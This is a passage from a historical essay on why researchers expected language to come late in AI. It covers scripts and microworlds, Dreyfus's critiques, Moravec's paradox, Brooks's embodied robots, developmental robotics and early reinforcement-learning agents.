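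Knowledge of a small subject did help speech recognition. Klinger gave results from October 1973 for Hearsay, a speech recogniser at Carnegie Mellon University, on four narrow tasks such as chess and medical diagnosis. Hearsay identified 89 per cent of the words correctly using both grammar and knowledge of the subject, 67 per cent using grammar alone, and 44 per cent using neither. But the vocabularies had only 28 to 76 words, and Klinger thought that success in artificial domains could not imply much about truly natural language.

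### Scripts for ordinary events

Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, and the psychologist Robert Abelson wanted programs that could follow stories about everyday life. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) proposed giving a program "scripts" that describe the usual course of events in familiar situations, unlike Weizenbaum's scripts, which were files of rules. The restaurant script has roles such as customer and waiter, props such as a menu and a bill, and a sequence in which the customer comes in, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. According to the psychologist Bower's (1979) summary of the theory, people carry hundreds of scripts, for situations such as riding a bus or visiting a dentist.

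Schank's group built a program called SAM that applied scripts to short texts. In one, John goes to a restaurant and orders a hot dog, but the waiter says there are none. John asks for a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he leaves. The text doesn't say whether John sat down, but SAM answered "probably", because customers in the script sit before they order. It also answered that he didn't pay, because he was angry about the burnt hamburger. The script included the possibility that a customer might leave without paying because the food was bad.

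Scripts run into trouble when a story contains an event they do not cover. Suppose John orders a hamburger, the fire alarm goes off, and he goes home. A program whose script has no fire alarms can stop at that sentence, or it can skip the sentence, use the script to fill the gap between ordering and leaving, and conclude that John ate and paid. Someone can add a branch for fire alarms, then others for power cuts and for waiters who faint. Schank and Abelson knew that scripts would not cover new situations, so they added "plans", general knowledge about how people pursue their goals, but somebody had to write this knowledge down too.

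### Dreyfus on microworlds

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought this difficulty had no end. He discussed a story in which a girl plans to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, and her friend objects that Jack already has one and will make her take it back. Following the story seems to require the rule that people don't want a second of something they already own. In a 1998 lecture at the University of Houston, Dreyfus pointed out that this rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions, such as a child with too many marbles. The rule also doesn't obviously belong under birthdays, toys or gifts, so it is hard to say where a program should look for it.

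Dreyfus objected to the blocks world in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981), arguing that a microworld is not a small piece of the real one. What blocks are to children depends on playing, sharing, building and tidying up, and therefore on the rest of human life. A microworld keeps only a set of objects and rules, and he argued that joining many such sets would not restore what was lost.

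In Winograd's SHRDLU dialogue, the user types "the blue pyramid is mine", and adds that he owns the blocks that are not red but nothing that supports a pyramid. SHRDLU correctly works out that the user doesn't own the box, because there is a pyramid in it. But the program treats ownership only as a label on an object, with no connection to buying, lending or stealing.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, agreed that SHRDLU did not understand ownership, but thought programmers could fix this by adding tests. The program could recall how it got the box, look for a receipt, or treat a request to move somebody else's box differently. Dreyfus doubted that any list of tests would be enough, because each test depends on further customs. They disagreed partly about whether ordinary understanding consists of things that someone could list. Cyc later failed to learn by reading, which gave Dreyfus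 some support.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, admitted in a funding proposal around 1970 that almost everything true in a microworld would be false in the real world. They thought microworlds could still be useful, as frictionless surfaces are in physics. But physicists can add friction later and keep the original laws, whereas Winograd had no comparable way to extend SHRDLU from its microworld to everyday life.

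Papert had also attacked Dreyfus's earlier writings on AI in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus called programs impossible when a beginner could write them, and treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as proof that none existed. This is a fair warning about any argument from what seems impossible, including Bar-Hillel's. But Dreyfus correctly predicted that microworlds would not grow into programs with common sense.

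### Winograd changes his mind

By the mid-1980s Winograd had come to agree with much of Dreyfus's criticism. *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with Fernando Flores, argued that computers cannot understand language. In one example, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The other person says yes, and when asked where, says it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. Winograd and Flores concluded that no definition fixes what "water" means, because its meaning depends on the situation and on what the speakers want.

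They also held that speaking is mainly a way of making commitments, such as requests and promises, and that a program cannot commit itself to anything. They thought programmers should build tools that help people track their commitments to one another, and Flores's company sold a messaging program based on this idea.

The eggplant example is good evidence against defining words one at a time, but the argument about commitment concerns what should count as understanding. A program that makes no commitments might still answer the question about water correctly. Winograd and Flores had a case for denying that such a program understood the question, but not for predicting that nobody could build one.

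### Two lessons, and what they left out

People drew two lessons from these programs. ELIZA seemed to show that a program can talk fluently without understanding, and SHRDLU seemed to show that a program can understand only if its world is tiny. Anyone who accepted both lessons had a reason to expect language to come late in AI, because a program that talked about everything would probably be using tricks rather than understanding, and one that really understood would first need a description of the whole world.

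ELIZA supports the first lesson only for a narrow kind of talk. It kept a conversation going by repeating the user's own words back to a user who was willing to treat it as a therapist. This is good evidence that people readily believe that a machine understands, and a good reason not to judge programs by a pleasant chat. It is little evidence about whether a program could discuss boats, law and cooking without knowing anything about them, because ELIZA was not built to do that.

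The failure to extend SHRDLU and the restaurant script is strong evidence that hand-written rules scale badly. The rules interfere with one another, their exceptions have exceptions, and adding a rule gets harder as the number of rules grows. The claim that machines must learn about the world in some other way before they can handle language also assumes that this knowledge can't come from language itself. ELIZA, SHRDLU and SAM didn't test that assumption, because none of them learned from large amounts of text.

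Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described AI as a contest between people who wanted computers to manipulate symbols that represent the world and people who wanted to model the brain. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, they wrote that the commonsense problem had remained unsolved for twenty years, that researchers such as Winograd had abandoned AI, and that a new generation was turning to neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples.

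SHRDLU also avoided the problems of seeing and handling physical objects. Its blocks were only entries in a list and shapes on a screen, so it didn't need a camera to find them or a real hand to move them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later rejected blocks worlds largely because they left out this work.

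## Where did language stand in Moravec's paradox?

Robots that had to find real objects did far worse than SHRDLU's simulated arm. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, could steer around obstacles, but it took five hours to cover 30 metres. Hans Moravec, who had worked on the Cart for his doctorate, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks made similar observations in the 1980s, but people now call the contrast Moravec's paradox.

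Chess was a good example of the paradox. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, described two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon that ranked among the world's top hundred players when somebody typed in the moves. But a robot that could find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would still have been complicated and unreliable.

The paradox is the best-known rule about which abilities machines will acquire first. Moravec never said clearly where language belongs in that order.

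### Evolution and the retina

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Human ancestors survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving, and natural selection organised large parts of the brain for those tasks. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They find walking easier than chess because a great deal of neural machinery handles walking without their noticing, while their brains are poorly suited to chess. If this is right, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much computing it needs.

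Arithmetic was Moravec's extreme example of a task that computers do better than people. By 1873 William Shanks had spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, and the digits past the 527th were wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement. He grouped common sense with perception and movement, and remarked that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

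He based his estimate of the brain's power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the calculation in full. The retina checks about a million points of the image for edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each check:

1,000,000 points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

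This is 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

The first line helps explain why early vision programs did so badly. According to Moravec, AI researchers from 1960 to 1990 used computers that ran at about 1 MIPS, a thousandth of the speed he thought was needed to do the work of a retina.

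The second line is shakier, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. In 1991 Moravec used the same figure for the retina but multiplied it by only 10,000. He supported his later estimate of 100 million MIPS with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth as much. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, so this comparison is weak evidence. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called his estimate for the brain "a risky extrapolation".

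Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, before 2030. On a rough comparison, this was a good forecast. By 2022 a graphics card for video games could do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The household robots he expected to come with such computers are much further behind.

### Language in the flood and in the robots

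In the 1998 article, Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, which flooded first. Chess and theorem proving are the foothills, which the water had just reached. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the mountain peaks, and he expected the water to cover them within another half century.

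None of these labels is language, and the closest is social interaction, which is on a peak. Moravec also wrote that when the highest peaks are covered, machines will be able to interact "as intelligently as any human on any subject". He therefore placed language last, at least in the form of full conversation.

Moravec knew that computers could already do some language tasks. He listed reading text, recognising speech and translating among the recent successes of faster computers. One of his examples was Sphinx II, which Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. After learning from hundreds of hours of volunteers' recordings, it recognised a vocabulary of several thousand words from any English speaker.

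Moravec also planned four generations of general-purpose robots, each with roughly the mental ability of a more advanced animal than the last. The table combines his dates from 1991 with his computing figures from 2000.

| Generation | Dates | MIPS | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 5,000 | lizard | carries out programmed chores |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 100,000 | mouse | learns from success and failure, and from hearing "good" or "bad" |
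| Third | 2020–2030 | 5 million | monkey | rehearses tasks in a simulation, and answers questions about its actions |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 100 million | human | reasons abstractly |

Conversation first appears in Moravec's third generation of robots. In his example, someone asks a robot why there are candles on the table. The robot consults its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and explains that it put the candles there to please its owner, who enjoys eating by candlelight. Moravec expected this ability from a machine with the computing power of a monkey, even though monkeys can't answer such questions. He seems to have thought that building the simulation was the hard part and that putting its contents into words would take little extra work.

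Moravec also expected first-generation robots to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals about twenty years before any robot could explain why people put candles on the dinner table. Instead, ChatGPT could discuss candlelit dinners in 2022, when no robot could cook one.

In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) addressed language more directly. He compared conscious thought to ripples on a deep pool and predicted that reasoning programs would continue to lack "comprehensive verbal common sense". He thought the best route to intelligence was to build up from perception and movement, as evolution had, and doubted that anyone could start with conscious reasoning and work down. This is a version of the route claim, and Brooks defended a similar one. But Moravec grouped programs for text and speech with programs for vision, because all of them weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses against the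 data. Language models have more in common with these programs than with theorem provers.

### Recent but effortless

Moravec's argument contains two ways of judging whether a skill will be hard for a machine, by how long the skill has been evolving and by whether people do it unconsciously. The computer scientist Donald Knuth used only the second when he remarked that AI could do essentially everything that requires "thinking" but little of what people and animals do "without thinking". Minsky did the same in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he wrote that people are "least aware" of what their minds do best.

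For most skills, age and effort give the same prediction about how hard the skill will be for a machine. Walking is ancient and effortless, while algebra is recent and laborious. Language is recent but effortless, so the two tests disagree. Estimates of when people began to talk usually run from about 50,000 to several hundred thousand years ago, so judged by age, language should be about as easy for a machine as chess. But people talk without thinking about how they do it. English speakers say "a big red block" and not "a red big block", though few of them could state the rule. Judged by effort, language should be nearly as hard as walking.

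The psychologist Steven Pinker counted language as hard. In *The Language Instinct* (1994) he wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples of problems that seem easy but are hard were recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. He expected machines to threaten the jobs of stock analysts well before those of gardeners, receptionists and cooks. He was right that gardeners and cooks were safe for decades, but receptionists were less safe because much of their work is answering questions.

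The test of age can't explain why chess was easy for computers if a skill counts as old whenever it relies on older abilities. A defender of the test could count language as old in this way, because it relies on hearing and on judging what other people want. Moravec made this kind of point about office work, writing that clerks recognise written symbols the way their ancestors recognised berries. But chess would then count as old too, because players rely on their eyes and on their sense of an opponent's plans.

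### What came first

The dates below are approximate and mark when programs could do each task about as well as people, or well enough for wide use.

| Task | Age of the skill | Effort for people | When programs did it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion-level chess | recent | high | 1997 |
| Naming objects in photographs | ancient | low | about 2015 |
| Transcribing speech | recent | low | late 2010s |
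| Open-ended written conversation | recent | low | 2022 |
| Mathematics olympiad problems | recent | high | 2025 |
| General housework | ancient | low | not yet |

The test of age does better on language, because programs mastered conversation before housework. It fails on photographs, because vision is one of the oldest skills in the table and programs mastered this part of it early. The test of effort also fails on photographs, and it puts conversation and olympiad mathematics in the wrong order, because programs mastered the mathematics later even though it takes people far more effort. Both tests get chess and housework right, but those are the examples that made the paradox famous.

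In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that the paradox rests on hand-picked tasks and found that nobody had ever tested it. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and see whether the two are inversely related. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them. They ignore thousands that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and mostly ignore those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Narayanan argued that anyone who leaves out both groups will find an inverse relationship among the tasks that remain.

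This is a strong objection to using the paradox to predict what machines will do next. It is weaker against Moravec's 1988 claim, which compared particular tasks and was correct at the time. Narayanan also pointed out that computer vision used to be a standard example of a hard problem, and that people stopped citing it after programs improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. He noted that the main ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book.

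Narayanan also rejected the evolutionary explanation. He suggested that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without the older abilities beneath it. The early reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed domains, where the programmers could specify all the rules. Narayanan thought that whether a domain is closed or open is a better guide to difficulty than a skill's evolutionary age. This fits SHRDLU, which worked only in its world of blocks. It doesn't explain why conversation came early, because conversation is about as open as a domain can be.

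### Robot hands in 2025 and 2026

The difficulty robots have in handling objects is still the best evidence for the paradox. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives results from two simulated tests. On RLBench, a set of 18 short tasks such as stacking objects, the best method succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time, up from about 48 per cent in 2022. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 longer household activities, chosen by surveying people about what they want robots to do. The best team in its 2025 contest completed only 12.4 per cent of the tasks it faced. The report's summary calls these "real household tasks", but the homes were simulated.

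Results with physical robots depend heavily on the task. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence in *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

| Task | Reported success |
|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | over 99%, according to roboticists they interviewed |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours without help | 99.4% |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% |
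| Folding harder items such as jeans | 75% |
| Lacing shoes | 83% |

Most of these figures come from the companies that built the robots. The robots were usually three to ten times slower than people and were rarely tested with unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar rooms. No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen, and only specialised cooking machines had made pasta or a salad.

Robots that only have to move around did much better. By late 2025, the American company Waymo's driverless taxis were making about 450,000 trips a week, according to Stanford HAI. Evolutionary age can't explain this difference, because animals were finding their way around long before any of them had hands. Rivière and Denain attribute it mainly to how much error each task allows. A robot can be ten centimetres off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

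Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds general-purpose software for robots, offers another explanation in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company attempted a list of everyday tasks set by an outside roboticist, Benjie Holson, including using a key, washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. It started with a model that had already learned from a wide range of robot movements, and gave it up to about nine hours of extra data for most tasks. The robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average. A model that had learned from images and text but not from robots succeeded at none of the tasks after the same extra training.

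The company attributes Moravec's paradox to missing data. Programmers can't write rules for skills they perform unconsciously, but a machine can learn such skills from enough examples. The web has a great many captioned pictures but very little data on how hard to press on a sponge. The company sells this approach and ran the experiment itself, so the result needs independent confirmation. Still, the comparison shows that knowledge from text and pictures was not enough to control these robots.

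If the company is right, Knuth and Minsky correctly identified which skills would be too hard to program with handwritten rules. Their remarks are much less informative about programs that learn from examples. People can't explain how they form sentences, but they have written trillions of words, and each sentence is an example of the skill. They can't explain how they scrub a pan either, and almost nobody has recorded the movements and forces involved. Mistakes are also less serious in text, since a reader can usually get past a badly chosen word, while a robot that grips a glass slightly wrong may break it.

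## Why did some researchers want a body before a language?

Rodney Brooks, who led MIT's mobile robot group, thought AI researchers should change the order in which they worked because robots had so much trouble with ordinary rooms. The field had started with chess, logic and typed conversation and left perception for later. Brooks wanted to start with a machine that could cross a room without hitting anything, then add abilities one at a time, with language near the end. Other researchers took the idea further and tried to raise robots in stages, much as Turing had proposed with his child machine.

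### Allen, layer by layer

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) reports that the dominant view in the mid-1980s was that a robot needed separate systems for sensing, planning and execution. The sensing system built a model of the world from camera or sonar readings, the planning system used the model to choose actions, and the execution system carried them out. The robot could do nothing until all three systems worked.

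In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks divided a robot's control program by behaviour. Each layer connected the sensors to the motors, and the lower layers could run the robot without the higher ones. His first robot, Allen, stood about 30 inches tall and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes.

Layer 0 keeps Allen from hitting things. It treats every obstacle as exerting a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. It adds up these forces, and if the total is large enough, the robot turns and moves in the direction of the total force. A separate module stops the robot if something is straight ahead. With only this layer, Allen found an empty space and stayed there until somebody came near, and two people could herd it through a doorway.

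Layer 1 makes Allen wander. About every ten seconds it picks a new heading and combines it with the forces from layer 0, so the robot goes roughly that way but steers around obstacles. The combined command replaces layer 0's command to run away, a step Brooks called suppression. The rest of layer 0 keeps running, so Allen still stops when something blocks its path. Brooks named the design the subsumption architecture because higher layers subsume, or take over, the roles of lower ones.

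Layer 2 gives Allen a destination. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this layer blocks the wandering, looks for a long stretch of free space and sends headings towards the far end of it. The lower layers may push the robot off course, so layer 2 measures how far the wheels have taken it and corrects the heading. Sometimes a false echo put the goal behind a wall, and Allen stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancelled out. After a few idle seconds, it looked for a new goal. Brooks had intended this layer to use cameras, but the software wasn't ready, so it used sonar like the lower layers.

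Brooks's robot Allen ran for some hours without a collision, although Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had moved slowly. He planned eight levels of competence, up to reasoning about how objects behave and changing plans accordingly, but none of them involved language.

### The world as its own model

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) explained that his robots could manage without a detailed internal model because "the world is its own best model." He wrote that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it often enough.

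His example was Herbert, a robot that wandered into offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The module that found cans drove the robot until a can was in front of it. The arm received no message from that module and began searching when its own sensors showed that the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

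People sometimes rely on the world in the same way. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) cites an experiment in which volunteers copied a pattern of blocks that the experimenters changed whenever the volunteers looked away. The volunteers noticed only the most drastic changes, which suggests that they kept looking back at the pattern instead of remembering it.

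Brooks turned the idea into a rule for research, the physical grounding hypothesis. It holds that an intelligent system has to connect to the world through sensors and motors and get all its knowledge that way. "Typed input and output are no longer of interest," he wrote. This strictest form of the route claim rules out ELIZA, SHRDLU and every other program that deals only in text. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks called situatedness and embodiment the two cornerstones of the approach. A situated robot deals directly with its surroundings instead of with a description of them, and an embodied one has a body.

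But a robot can sense only what is in front of it, and much of conversation is about things that are elsewhere, in the past or imaginary. In *Intelligence with Representation*, Steels accepted that a robot might not need internal descriptions for much of its sensing and moving, but argued that they become crucial for higher abilities. Brooks's own group had already needed something like a map for its robot Toto, which assigned a small piece of its control network to each landmark it came across and linked the pieces for neighbouring landmarks. This let Toto find its way to a place it could not see.

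Audiences often told Brooks that his methods would never scale up to some harder task. He replied that nobody complains when a medical program can't climb mountains, and that an elephant is worth studying even though it doesn't play chess. He also admitted that both sides were relying on hope. Traditional researchers hoped to extend programs that reasoned well in very simple worlds to messy ones, while he hoped to extend robots that did simple things in messy worlds to harder tasks.

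### What evolution spent its time on

Brooks based his order of work on how long evolution took to produce each ability. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago and mammals 250 million years ago. Humans arrived in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago and invented writing less than 5,000 years ago. More than 99.9 per cent of the history of life had therefore passed before humans appeared. Brooks concluded that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive and reproduce.

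Like Moravec's argument, Brooks's supports the claim that language would come last, because it puts language after perception and movement. But it weakens the idea that language is the hardest part of intelligence, because it holds that the hard problems are solved before language appears.

He considered the objection that evolution sped up once animals had symbols, so symbols were the key invention and AI could start with them. He answered that robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than his own because nobody had connected the symbols to the robots' sensors and motors. This was a fair criticism of robots in 1990, but a program that only reads and writes has no sensors or motors to connect its symbols to.

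Time is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. Evolution does not work towards a goal, so an ability may take a long time to evolve only because it depends on a rare chance change. And if language were simple for any creature that moves and perceives well, many animals would have it. Chimpanzees climb and see far better than any robot, yet only humans talk.

### Cog, a robot with a childhood

In 1993 Brooks turned from insect-like machines to a humanoid called Cog. Brooks and Stein (1993), in *Building Brains for Bodies*, proposed a five-year project to build a robot with sight, hearing, arms and "the beginnings of language". They chose a human shape partly because the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson had argued that people build abstract thought on bodily experience, as when they speak of confronting a problem. They therefore planned to put strain gauges along Cog's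 spine so that it could sense when it was off balance or carrying something heavy.

Cog was meant to learn language through the same kinds of steps as an infant. It would first match noises to things it could see, as babies find their hands by batting at toys that rattle. Then it would use the sight of faces to pick human voices out of background noise, and only after that begin to learn speech. Brooks and Stein planned to draw on studies of how children take turns, interpret tone of voice and use memorised phrases. They did not plan to use neural networks for the whole system, because they thought the gap between such networks and a complete brain was still too large. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher on the team, listed speech among Cog's future talents in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*.

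By 1998 Cog had a torso, head and arms with 21 independent ways of moving. It had learned which eye movement would bring a given spot to the centre of its view, and it used that knowledge to learn to point at what it saw. A member of the team told MIT News that the same software relearned the eye movements when the group fitted a new head with different mechanics. Brooks and colleagues also had a system that could notice a face, look at it, find the eyes and copy a nod or a shake of the head. They chose these skills because infants need to share attention with adults before adults can teach them much. A related robot, Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet, could tell praise from scolding by the tone of voice and babbled in reply.

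The project wound down in the early 2000s without producing a robot that could hold a conversation. Its most lasting effect was on the study of how people and robots interact.

### Teaching robots words

In 2001 Juyang Weng of Michigan State University and six colleagues, including the developmental psychologist Esther Thelen, published a general version of the plan in *Science*. Engineers normally write a program for a task they already understand, but Weng's group wanted them to write a "developmental program" without knowing which tasks the robot would face. After its "birth", the robot would learn from its own senses and actions and from human teachers. This became the research agenda of a field called developmental robotics.

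Some robots learned without a teacher. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner put a dog-shaped Sony robot on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite, a toy it could swat and another robot that answered its sounds. The program favoured actions whose results it was getting better at predicting, so it moved on from actions whose results it could already predict or could not learn to predict. The robot went from random movements to biting and swatting the right toys, and then to making sounds at the other robot. European researchers later built iCub, a humanoid about the size of a three-year-old, and shared its design so that many laboratories could run such experiments on the same body.

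Teaching words usually meant showing the robot an object, or pointing at it, while saying the name. In 2002 Deb Roy and Alex Pentland of MIT reported a test of whether sight helps a program find the words in speech. They recorded six adults playing with their infants using seven kinds of toys, such as balls, shoes and keys, and photographed the toys with a camera mounted on a robot. Their program received raw sound, with no list of words and no marks showing where words began or ended. It looked for stretches of sound that tended to occur with toys of a particular shape.

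| | With pictures | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of sound that were single words | 72% | 31% |
| Words linked to the right kind of toy | 57% | 13% |

Seeing the toys helped a great deal, as supporters of embodiment would expect. But the program was learning the names of seven kinds of toy, and it still got many of them wrong.

### What children can do without

Research on infants made this programme plausible. Dare Baldwin showed in the early 1990s that when toddlers of about 18 months hear a new word while playing with a toy, they check what the speaker is looking at and take the word as that object's name. Chen Yu and Linda Smith put small cameras on toddlers' heads and found that the toddlers learned a toy's name best when a parent said it while the toy filled the middle of the child's view, often because the child was holding it. Jana Iverson and Susan Goldin-Meadow found that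 children usually refer to an object by gesture, such as pointing, before they say its name.

These findings describe how sighted children who can move normally learn their first words, but children who lack some of these abilities also learn to talk. In their 1985 book *Language and Experience*, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a girl who had been blind since infancy. When they asked her at age three to "look up", she raised her hands, while blindfolded sighted children raised their faces. To Kelli, "look" meant to explore with the hands, and "touch" meant only to make contact. She also understood that other people looked with their eyes and could do so from a distance.

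Severe limits on movement affect language less than one might expect. Children with type II spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, can sit but never walk. Small studies in the early 2000s found that their language was, if anything, more advanced than that of other children their age. In 1962 Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak but understood complicated English.

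These cases are strong evidence against the idea that a learner must master walking or handling objects before language. They are weaker evidence that a learner needs no body at all, because nobody has observed a child whose only experience was of language. Kelli could hear and touch, and the children who could not walk could see and hear. All of them lived with people who talked to them about things they shared.

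More recently, in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child had worn between the ages of six and 25 months, together with transcripts of what adults said at the time. In a test on 22 words, it chose the right picture out of four 61.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. The network never acted on anything, so acting is not necessary for learning some first words. But it still benefited from the child's body, because the child had pointed the camera by moving around and choosing what to look at.

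### Why conversation did not follow

Work on robots with bodies produced useful results. In 2002 iRobot, a company Brooks had co-founded, began selling the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that found its way around a room by simple reactions, without a map. Developmental robots also helped psychologists learn about children. In 2015 Anthony Morse and colleagues used an iCub robot to predict that infants would link a new name to an object partly through the position of their own bodies when they saw it, and experiments with infants supported the prediction.

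The plan for language put speech after seeing, reaching and handling objects. Robots still handle objects badly, so a team that followed this order would not have started on conversation yet.

Slow teaching was another obstacle. Somebody had to show a robot each object in real time, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion word-pieces. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would need more than 30,000 years to hear that much. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of it, so lack of experience can't have been the robots' only problem. Their learning programs also got far less out of each example than a child does.

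Pointing works for teaching "ball", but nobody can point at "because", "promise" or "yesterday". Children seem to learn many such words by hearing them in sentences, as Kelli must have learned words for sight. The robots had too few sentences to learn this way.

People had to design each new layer or stage by hand. In 1990 Brooks's list of unsolved problems included how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together and how to automate the building of new ones. Hand-written behaviours were hard to scale up, a problem already familiar to people who wrote language programs.

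### The case for developmental AI now

Supporters of the approach accept much of this record. In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2024) write that developmental systems have not got beyond the abilities of children younger than toddlers, and still lack skills such as speech, reading and writing. Stefik and Price still think a machine should acquire its abilities in the order that children do. In their example, a toddler sees his father at a closet door with his arms full of parcels and runs over to open it. The child has worked out what his father wants, why he can't do it alone, and what would help.

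Stefik and Price object that language models learn to produce plausible text without knowing where a claim came from or testing it by acting. They illustrate the general danger with a captioning program from Fei-Fei Li's laboratory at Stanford, dating from about 2015, that described a photograph of a bronze statue in a Spanish square as a man riding a horse down a street. They think people laugh at this because they have played with toy animals and know that a real horse would not stand still on a pedestal. But later programs that learned from many more pictures and captions usually recognise a statue without ever having touched one, so the mistake is poor evidence that a machine needs a body. The point about testing claims is stronger, since a system that never acts has to rely on what people have reported.

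Researchers still run small experiments on robots that learn words and actions together. In 2025 Prasanna Vijayaraghavan, Jun Tani and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology taught a robot arm short commands about coloured blocks. The robot learned to carry out combinations of verb and noun that it had never practised, and it did better when its training included more combinations. This is a step towards understanding how sentences connect to movements, but the robot's vocabulary is closer in size to SHRDLU's than to a child's.

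Most roboticists have since reversed Brooks's order and started from a trained language model. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) gives SayCan as an early example. In this Google system, a language model suggests suitable steps for a request, and the robot chooses among actions it has already learned to perform. SayCan supports Brooks's point that somebody has to fit a robot's symbols to its body, but it also shows that this can be done after the machine has learned the language.

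## Why were agents expected to learn in environments first and invent language there?

Simulation removes much of what made robots slow to teach. Nothing breaks, a program can play thousands of rounds at once, and a computer can score the results without a human teacher. Between about 2013 and 2018, many leading researchers expected programs to develop general ability through trial and error in ever richer simulations. Some expected the programs to acquire language there too, either by learning it from a simulated teacher or by inventing their own to cooperate.

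The method was reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action and sometimes receives a reward. The reward is a number, such as a rise in the score. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely, so nobody has to show the agent the right move.

### Atari, Go and Universe

In 2015 the company DeepMind reported that one program design had learned to play 49 Atari video games from only the screen image and the score. It earned more than three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating human games, but its 2017 successor started from the rules alone, played itself for three days, and then beat the earlier version 100–0.

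These programs could each do only one thing. DeepMind trained its Atari program from scratch for every game, and OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) pointed out that nobody could explain the rules of a different board game to AlphaGo and expect it to play. OpenAI hoped that an agent with enough varied experience would quickly master unfamiliar tasks, so it built Universe, a platform on which an agent saw the pixels of a computer screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse. It launched with about a thousand environments, most of them simple browser games.

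Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product would be a general learning algorithm, which people could then apply to "robotics, natural language processing, and whatever else". This order makes language one of the later applications. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, suggested in *Issue 19* of his newsletter (Clark, 2016) that the new strategic battleground was environments and computing power rather than fixed datasets.

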